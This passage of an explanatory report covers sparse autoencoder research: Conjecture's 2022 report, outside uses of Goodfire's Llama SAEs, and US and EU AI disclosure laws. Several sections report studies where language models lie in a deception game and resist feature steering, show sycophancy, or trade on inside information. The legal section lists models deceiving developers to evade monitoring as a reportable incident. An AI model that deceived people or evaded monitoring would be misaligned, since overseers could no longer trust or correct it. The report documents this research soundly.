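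Anthropic had recently published evidence for superposition, and researchers needed a way to separate the overlapping features. Describing a signal as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary was an old idea, and another group had tried it on a language model in 2021. Sharkey's team wanted to know whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a very simple network, would find the right entries.

They tested this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They picked random directions to serve as the true features, twice as many as the data had dimensions, and made each data point by adding a few of them together at different strengths. Then they trained an SAE on the data and compared the features it learned with the true ones. If g₁, …, g_G are the true features and d₁, …, d_M the learned ones, the score was

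MMCS = (1/G) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(gⱼ, dᵢ).

The formula finds the closest learned feature for each true one and averages their cosine similarities, where a cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same. The SAE recovered the true features almost completely as long as the sparsity penalty λ stayed within a range of nearly a factor of ten. It also worked with a dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary.

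The results on a real language model were unclear. The team trained a small six-layer model and looked for indirect signs of success, such as whether SAEs of different sizes learned the same features. The signs looked too different from those in the artificial data to support a conclusion. The team also reported very weak evidence that the model packed more than 100,000 features into 256 dimensions, and warned that extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them.

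In April 2023, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* attributed the mismatch mainly to SAEs that had not been trained for long enough. The researchers now estimated that about 600 features in a tiny language model were easy to name, including one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

### How much later work owes to it

Two groups published larger studies in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues wrote in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that the Conjecture report had motivated their work. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two small open models, asked GPT-4 to describe each feature, and had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict where the feature would be active. The predictions were more accurate for SAE features than for neurons, random directions or directions found by two standard statistical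 methods, though the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer.

The SAEs also missed a lot. Replacing one layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. But a training run took less than an hour on a single graphics chip, so the method needed much less compute than Conjecture's warning had suggested, at least for small models and dictionaries. The researchers released their code. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, published the paper the next year as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), with the names in a different order.

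Anthropic gave the report less credit. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion data points from a one-layer language model, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham's team used. It describes the Conjecture report as an independent investigation prompted by Anthropic's paper on superposition, and calls the two methods similar. Trenton Bricken had commented on Conjecture's draft, so his team could have known the result before the public did. But Anthropic had already named dictionary methods as one of three possible strategies for dealing with superposition, and it would probably have reached this method anyway.

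In a later review of the post, Sharkey estimated that it had advanced the field by 0.1 to 4 months. He had reason to be generous, and the paper that credits the post most strongly is one he supervised and co-wrote, but his estimate is modest and fits the other evidence. He also thought the outcome partly justified Conjecture's habit of publishing rough results quickly, which critics had attacked in June 2023. That seems right for this post, but its success doesn't show that Conjecture's other rough results were worth publishing.

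Goodfire also cited the Conjecture report, which came 21 months before the company's first SAE. Researchers still name the report as one of the method's origins, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025).

### What outsiders did with Goodfire's SAEs

Goodfire said it released its Llama SAEs to speed up interpretability research. Between September 2025 and June 2026, at least four outside groups published studies that used them.

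Two of the studies concerned deception. One, *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), had 38 language models play a party game in which each had to either admit to leading the enemy faction, and probably lose, or lie. Every model lied at least once, though some played only two rounds. The researchers then used Goodfire's hosted tool to turn the features labelled as deception up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying. Turning down the banana feature in the same way did stop it from mentioning bananas.

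Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered the same model through Goodfire's service. They told it to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. It nearly always said yes when they turned down features for deception and role-play, and mostly said no when they turned them up. They designed the experiment to test whether such claims were just role-play, but did not regard the result as direct evidence of consciousness.

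Both groups tested a feature that Goodfire's software had labelled as tactical deception and misdirection. If that label were accurate, turning the feature down should have reduced the lying in the party game, so the game results are a reason to doubt that the "yes" answers were more honest. The game results are not decisive, though, because DeLeeuw's team may have turned down too few features at once. Goodfire reported in 2024 that SAEs often contain several near-copies of a feature, and that suppressing a behaviour frequently requires turning down more than one. Because Goodfire published this finding and both groups used the same SAE, a reader can at least see that the next experiment should turn down several near-copies together.

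In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama models 149 prompts that invited them to trade on inside information. SAE activity differed clearly between the answers that went ahead with a trade and those that refused. For the smaller model, the researchers could get feature names from Goodfire's service, and the most telling features included "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". These names suggest that the SAE was detecting text about placing a trade rather than anything ethical. For the 70B model, the researchers had only the downloaded file, with numbered features, so nobody could check its results this way.

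Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, studied a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They had a language model rewrite neutral answers to be more flattering in three steps, and less flattering in another three. They kept only the features in Goodfire's 8B SAE whose average activity never fell from one step to the next. Steering with these features made Llama less sycophantic than any comparable method they tried. Some features had unhelpful names, such as one about list markers in German and Russian, so the researchers generated new names from their own data.

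The fourth study, *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), used Goodfire's SAEs for two of its six models. The researchers used 1,000 school mathematics problems to look for features linked to reasoning, then steered those features on tests of mathematics, science and logic.

As of December 2026, no outside study was known to have used Goodfire's SAEs for DeepSeek R1. R1 is probably too large for most groups to work with. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) used an SAE for a smaller model trained on R1's output, which has 8 billion weights, about one-eightieth as many as R1. Fudan University in Shanghai had released that SAE, and people can browse it online in Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1*.

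Download counts are weak evidence of use. An April 2025 copy of Goodfire's download page for the 70B SAE shows five downloads in the previous month. Hugging Face counts only requests for certain files, so it may have missed some downloads, and many people would have used the hosted service instead at that time.

### What they could have used instead

Other groups had released SAEs before Goodfire did. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest. Fudan University published Llama Scope (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, about ten weeks before Goodfire released its SAE for the same model.

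Goodfire's smaller SAE was fairly easy to replace. Bohacek's team chose layer 19 because they thought no other layer of the model had a public SAE, but the researcher Andy Arditi had released SAEs for several other layers of the same chat version of Llama. Fudan's SAEs, trained on the base version, also work to some extent on the chat version, and *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) used one there. Researchers can also train their own SAEs, as *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) did for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and all 28 layers of a Qwen model.

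The 70B SAE was harder to replace. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (January 2025) trained its own SAEs on every layer of Llama 3.1 70B, but each had only 8,192 features, the same as the number of dimensions in the model's activity. Goodfire's has about 65,000. SAEs are mainly used to separate concepts that overlap in the model's activity, and an SAE with no more features than dimensions has little room to do that. Both deception studies relied on Llama 3.3 70B, so without Goodfire they would probably have had to use a smaller model or give up feature steering.

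Goodfire's SAEs seem to have mattered less by late 2026. Four studies from July to November used Gemma Scope, and three of them also used Llama Scope. The four were the two just mentioned, *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). None listed a Goodfire SAE. Four papers are a small sample, but there is a practical reason to choose the other SAEs. Following a concept through a model requires SAEs for many layers, and Goodfire released an SAE for only one layer of each Llama model it covered.

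Releases also influence which models people study. The paper on grammatical number uses its two larger models "on account of their publicly available SAEs", although both dated from 2024. Volunteers and companies have since released SAEs for newer open models, including Alibaba's for Qwen, and Neuronpedia lists many of them. But nobody outside the large developers can do the same for a model whose weights are private. Withholding therefore leads outsiders to study the models they can get, which may not be the ones that matter most for safety.

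### After Ember closed

Early users of Goodfire's hosted tool in 2024 liked how little work it took. One reader of the LessWrong post *Play with SAEs on Llama 3* praised the range of concepts, the clear names and how well steering worked. He planned to use the tool to see which features a jailbreak switches on.

Goodfire deprecated the tool in February 2026, but the weights are still available. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* lets anyone browse the larger SAE's features. Visitors cannot run their own text through it, though they can ask Neuronpedia's staff to enable this.

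Other researchers mostly lost the ability to experiment without expensive hardware. At the usual precision, the 70 billion weights of the larger Llama model take up about 140 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary graphics card. In 2025 a student could steer that model from a laptop, but now has to rent several processors and write the steering code.

Published experiments also became harder to repeat exactly. Berg's team turned features down to a strength of −0.6, and what that number means depends on Goodfire's scale. In its 2024 tool, Goodfire set the limits for each feature by the highest activity it had seen in its own sample of texts. If the later service worked the same way, someone repeating the study would have to estimate those maximums, because the download contains only the SAE. In that case, Goodfire could fix the problem by publishing the maximum for each feature.

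### Which costs are documented?

Conjecture left the code out of its 2022 report to save time, and promised to include it in any final version. By June 2023 the three researchers had left the company. Outsiders who wanted to extend the work had to rebuild the artificial-data experiments because the code was proprietary, according to *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Bricken at Anthropic and another researcher, Adam Shai, had each rebuilt them too. This probably wasted little time, since the experiments were simple and Sharkey answered questions. Rebuilding them also confirmed the result better than reusing the code would have.

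**Errors that nobody outside can find.** The documented cases all come from work that was public, because outsiders cannot report errors in work they have never seen. In the Conjecture report, Sharkey's team had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, M:

(λ/M) Σ|fᵢ|.

Doubling the size of the dictionary halved the penalty for using each feature. This is probably partly why the team found that larger dictionaries needed a larger λ. Sharkey recalled that Logan Smith, one of Cunningham's co-authors, noticed the mistake.

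A problem with the penalty itself came up in the discussion of Sharkey's review. He thought it made SAEs underestimate how active a feature is, and a reader offered an example. Suppose an SAE with one feature has to rebuild the number 2, and guesses x. With a penalty of x for using the feature, its loss is

(2 − x)² + x,

which is smallest at x = 1.5, so training rewards a wrong answer. Goodfire's first SAE used a penalty of this kind too.

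Other errors appear only when someone tries to use the files. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* found that a popular software library loaded the Llama Scope SAEs incorrectly. The library did not rescale the model's activity to the size the SAEs required, and it left out a threshold below which a feature should count as inactive. The resulting features were useless, and anyone who relied on the library could have blamed the SAEs. The researchers wrote the missing steps by hand and published them.

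Published scores are a poor substitute for the files. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that common measures of SAE quality are about the same for a trained language model as for one with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a company published only those scores, readers couldn't tell whether its SAE had found anything the model had learned.

Nobody can check Safe Superintelligence's (SSI's) claim that safety will stay ahead of capabilities, and whether an outside check would find anything wrong is a matter of opinion. The deception studies show the kind of problem a check can find. A company that used Goodfire's deception features as an alarm might have trusted the features' names, and DeLeeuw's experiments suggest that would have been a mistake.

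Someone who has spent three years on secret projects has little to show the next employer. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and the people affected are hard to find. The nearest evidence is indirect, such as the lower pay that biologists accepted for the freedom to publish. Sharkey's case does show how a public record helps. A reader who reviewed the 2022 post assumed at first that it had reproduced Anthropic's results. Because the post was dated, Sharkey could easily show that this was impossible, and the reader said he was now more impressed.

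| Cost | What has happened | What people only argue |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated work | At least three groups rebuilt Conjecture's experiments | That the field as a whole loses much time this way |
| Undetected errors | Outsiders found faults in work that was public | That withheld work contains similar faults |
| Unchecked safety claims | Outsiders found that features labelled as deception did not stop lying | That SSI's claims would fail a similar test |
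| Invisible records | One researcher used a dated post to correct a mistake about credit | That secrecy harms careers |

### Between secrecy and publication

Conjecture showed its draft to a few people elsewhere, including Bricken, before publishing it. If it had not published, Anthropic would still have had the idea, but Cunningham's team might not have. Nobody on that team is thanked in the post, and several were newcomers from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. They published before Anthropic did, with far less computing power. A company that shares only with people it already trusts may leave out those who would do the most with the work.

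Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety* offers removed features to safety researchers, a narrower version of this arrangement. The company has not announced how many researchers asked for the features or how many it turned down, and no published study is known to have used them. Perhaps few researchers asked because they could train their own SAE.

Goodfire opened its hosted service 18 days before it released the SAEs for download, which gave it a short commercial advantage with almost no harm to anyone else. A longer delay can do far more harm. Cunningham's team published nine months after the Conjecture report. If Sharkey is right that the report sped up the field by at most four months, other groups would have found the method within about that time, and a nine-month delay would have eliminated the gain.

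Both companies published some useful negative results. Conjecture's unclear language model results gave others a problem to solve. A paragraph about near-copies of features in a long Goodfire post changes how a reader should interpret a study that came out a year later. Publishing unfinished results can also mislead. Sharkey regretted giving the figure of 100,000 features, because many people took it more seriously than his team had, despite the warnings around it. He thought it would have been better to leave out the number or the language model results.

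**Review by a trusted outsider** is the arrangement with the weakest record. Conjecture planned for such review, but none of the three companies has published an outsider's verdict on research it withheld. Apollo Research's reports on OpenAI will be a better test, though they concern a larger developer. Goodfire could easily test the arrangement on the features it removed. A reviewer would need only the original SAE to judge whether those features were as harmful as Goodfire thought, and whether the filter had also removed ones that safety researchers need.

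## What does the law require these companies to disclose?

Conjecture, Goodfire and SSI have each decided what to show outsiders. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now passed laws that require some AI developers to disclose certain information. How these laws affect a company depends mostly on how much computing power it uses for a single model, whether it releases the model, and how much revenue it earns.

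### The thresholds

All three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one. A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The $8 billion SSI raised from investors does not count as revenue.

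California passed SB 53 in September 2025 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers in Illinois have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

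The thresholds in the EU AI Act of 2024 are lower and do not depend on revenue. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer has further duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
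|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²³; further duties over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue for the heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Duties from the start of training | Report critical incidents within 15 days; protect employees | Report critical incidents within 72 hours | Report critical incidents within 72 hours; protect employees | Notify the Commission of a model that will pass 10²⁵, if it is meant for the EU market |
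| Duties on internal use | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months | Same | Same | No separate duty |
| Duties at release | Short public report; large developers add their risk assessments | Same | Same | Documentation, copyright policy and public summary of training data; over 10²⁵, also safety testing and incident reports |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

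A large developer in any of the three states must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, even if it has not released a model. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

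Most kinds of critical incident that developers must report are ones in which someone has already been harmed. Developers must also report, even if no one has been harmed, when a model deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

### Safe Superintelligence as an example

SSI has no reported revenue and has announced no model, but it expects to have ten times as much computing power by the middle of 2027. The total for a training run is

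C = n × p × t,

where n is the number of chips, p the useful operations each performs per second, and t the length of the run in seconds. Suppose SSI has 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. (SSI has not published its real figures.) A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all of them for about 289 days. With 100,000 such chips it would take 29 days. The expansion could therefore make a frontier model a month's work for SSI.

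The thresholds in these laws are based on the computing used for a single model, not on the chips a company owns, so a company could spend years on small experiments without crossing one. If SSI has started a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, it is already a frontier developer in California, and outsiders would not necessarily know. Only large developers have to register or publish a framework, so the status of a company without revenue can stay unannounced until it releases something.

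| SSI's situation | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| No training run near 10²⁶, nothing released | No duties as a frontier developer | No duties |
| A run meant to pass 10²⁶, nothing released | Incident reports and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk; employee protections in California and Illinois | Notice to the Commission, if SSI intends to sell in the EU |
| First release of that model | A short public report as well | All the duties in the first table, if SSI offers the model in the EU |
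| Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Framework, risk summaries and fuller public reports; a statement of ownership in New York and Illinois; an annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | No change |

As of December 2026, only the California and EU laws are in force. New York's law will apply to SSI only if SSI develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in that state.

Researchers would learn very little from the short report. SSI would have to publish its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. It would not have to include any test results until it qualified as a large developer. If SSI released a model in June 2027 and earned $600 million by December, it would qualify in January 2028.

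Under the state laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to any third party for use, so even a private contract with one customer counts. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so SSI could let Nvidia or another investor test a frontier model without publishing anything. A developer has to publish a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, but none of the three laws defines how much learning amounts to a substantial modification. It is therefore unclear when SSI would have to publish a new report if its model kept learning after release, as it reportedly might.

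SSI's case also shows a weakness in the revenue threshold, because SSI has more money than most developers but would not qualify as a "large frontier developer". SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that this term covers "well-resourced" companies. The legislature would have to change the law for any recommendation to take effect.

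The affiliate rule probably doesn't close this gap. Nvidia's and Alphabet's revenue would count towards SSI's only if one of them controlled it. At SSI's last reported valuation of $32 billion, $5 billion would have bought less than a sixth of the company.

If SSI became a large developer, it would have to tell New York and Illinois who owns 5% or more of it, and who owned that much in the previous five years. The states must publish the names of the developers that file, but neither law expressly requires them to publish the owners' names.

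### Why Goodfire and Conjecture probably fall outside

A run of 10²⁶ operations on the chips in the example would take about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, more than five times the highest estimate of Conjecture's total funding and about two-thirds of what Goodfire has raised. Neither company is known to have trained anything on this scale. Conjecture announced that it was closing in March 2026, before two of the state laws took effect, and Britain had no comparable law.

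Goodfire mostly studies models that other companies trained. Firms that only use, host or build applications on someone else's models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Goodfire's sparse autoencoders are also not general-purpose models, because each one only reconstructs the activity of one layer of a model.

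It is harder to tell how these laws apply to Goodfire's plan to improve models by training them with interpretability tools. Suppose it retrains a customer's model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, adding a tiny amount of computing of its own. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, so Goodfire would not qualify. Illinois's definition lacks that wording, so someone could read it to cover a company that retrains an existing frontier model, though that seems an unlikely reading of a law about developers. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing.

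Other companies' documents may still mention Goodfire. OpenAI must register in New York as a large developer, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and large developers must summarise how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. Such a summary could reveal that Goodfire worked on a model, but not what it found.

Illinois bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other. Anthropic bought a stake in Goodfire in 2025, so unless it has sold those shares, it could not choose Goodfire for its annual audit.

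### What a company may black out, and who can check

All three states let a developer redact the documents it must publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. None of their laws defines a trade secret, so the ordinary legal meaning presumably applies. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

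Companies would normally redact an infohazard on public safety grounds, so a redacted document could show which reason a company gives for withholding something. But a company can cite several grounds at once, or describe them so vaguely that the reader learns nothing. Conjecture's policy never required it to state its reasons publicly, and SSI has never done so.

It is harder to check whether a company's reason for a redaction is true. In California and New York, no official has the specific job of comparing the redacted text with the original. An attorney general who sued over a defective document could presumably obtain the full version. New York has a new office, DIGIT, to oversee the law, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review safety frameworks. The New York State Senate's text of the Act does not expressly entitle either to see what a company has blacked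 out, but DIGIT could address this itself because it can add reporting requirements by regulation.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further, requiring a large developer to give its auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor then writes a report, and the developer publishes a redacted version and sends that version to the state. The auditor therefore sees more than the government does. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the law forbids making payment depend on the result.

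EU officials have much broader access than the public. The Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and examine the model itself, including through its source code. Its staff must keep trade secrets confidential. The public gets only a summary of the training data, in which developers can protect trade secrets by describing their sources in general terms.

Companies send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to state officials in confidence, and all three states exempt these documents from public records requests. Officials will publish anonymised totals each year, beginning with California in 2027. If SSI reported that a model had deceived its staff, outside researchers might learn only that an unnamed developer had reported an incident of that kind.

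### Employees who report a danger

California bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report either a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate. These provisions don't protect an employee who tells a journalist or a researcher at another company.

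Once an employee shows in court that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that compared the three states' laws, notes that these employees can sue for retaliation themselves and recover their legal fees. The right to sue matters for a company like SSI because the state can collect SB 53's civil penalties only from large developers. An employee's lawsuit could be the only direct way to enforce the law against a frontier developer without revenue.

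Illinois has a similar ban on retaliation, but its Act expressly creates no right to sue. New York's RAISE Act has no section on employees, though the state's general labour law protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. European rules now cover breaches of the AI Act and can also protect someone who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act.

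It is unclear how the state laws apply to Goodfire's researchers inside OpenAI. The researchers may assess catastrophic risks there, but their employer, Goodfire, is not a frontier developer. California's definition of a covered employee does not specify the employer, so a court might include them.

Most of Goodfire's staff have only the general whistleblower protections. California protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government, and the federal trade secrets law protects anyone who gives a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. British law also limited Conjecture's rule that anyone who leaked on purpose would lose their job, because a contract cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a danger to health and safety to the proper authority.

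### Voluntary promises and federal law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Conjecture, Goodfire and SSI are not among the reported signatories. Three of the signatories or their parent companies have invested in SSI or Goodfire, but an investor's promise does not bind the companies it funds.

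Congress may replace some of the state rules. The administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order and other measures, but none of these was a statute as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would let stronger state laws remain in force. Its full text had not been published when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described it.

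### What the laws leave alone

None of the four laws requires a company to publish its research findings, failed experiments, training programs or model weights. The large developers' frameworks will describe how they test for catastrophic risk, which could help outsiders judge their precautions, but a company that discovers a better way to detect deception in models can keep it secret.

None of these laws prohibits a company from publishing a general idea that would speed up AI, the kind of infohazard that worried Conjecture. Lawmakers defined the dangers in terms of what a finished model might do, so the company decides whether to publish such an idea.

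The ban on misleading statements could make a cautious company say less. If SSI became a large developer and repeated that its safety would always stay ahead of its capabilities, California could fine it if the claim was materially misleading about catastrophic risk and SSI had no reasonable basis for it. SSI would avoid that liability by saying only what the law requires it to disclose.

Developers must keep the unredacted text of a document for five years only if they had to publish that document. This rule would not have covered Conjecture's secret projects even if these laws had applied to the company, so its owners could delete them when it closes.
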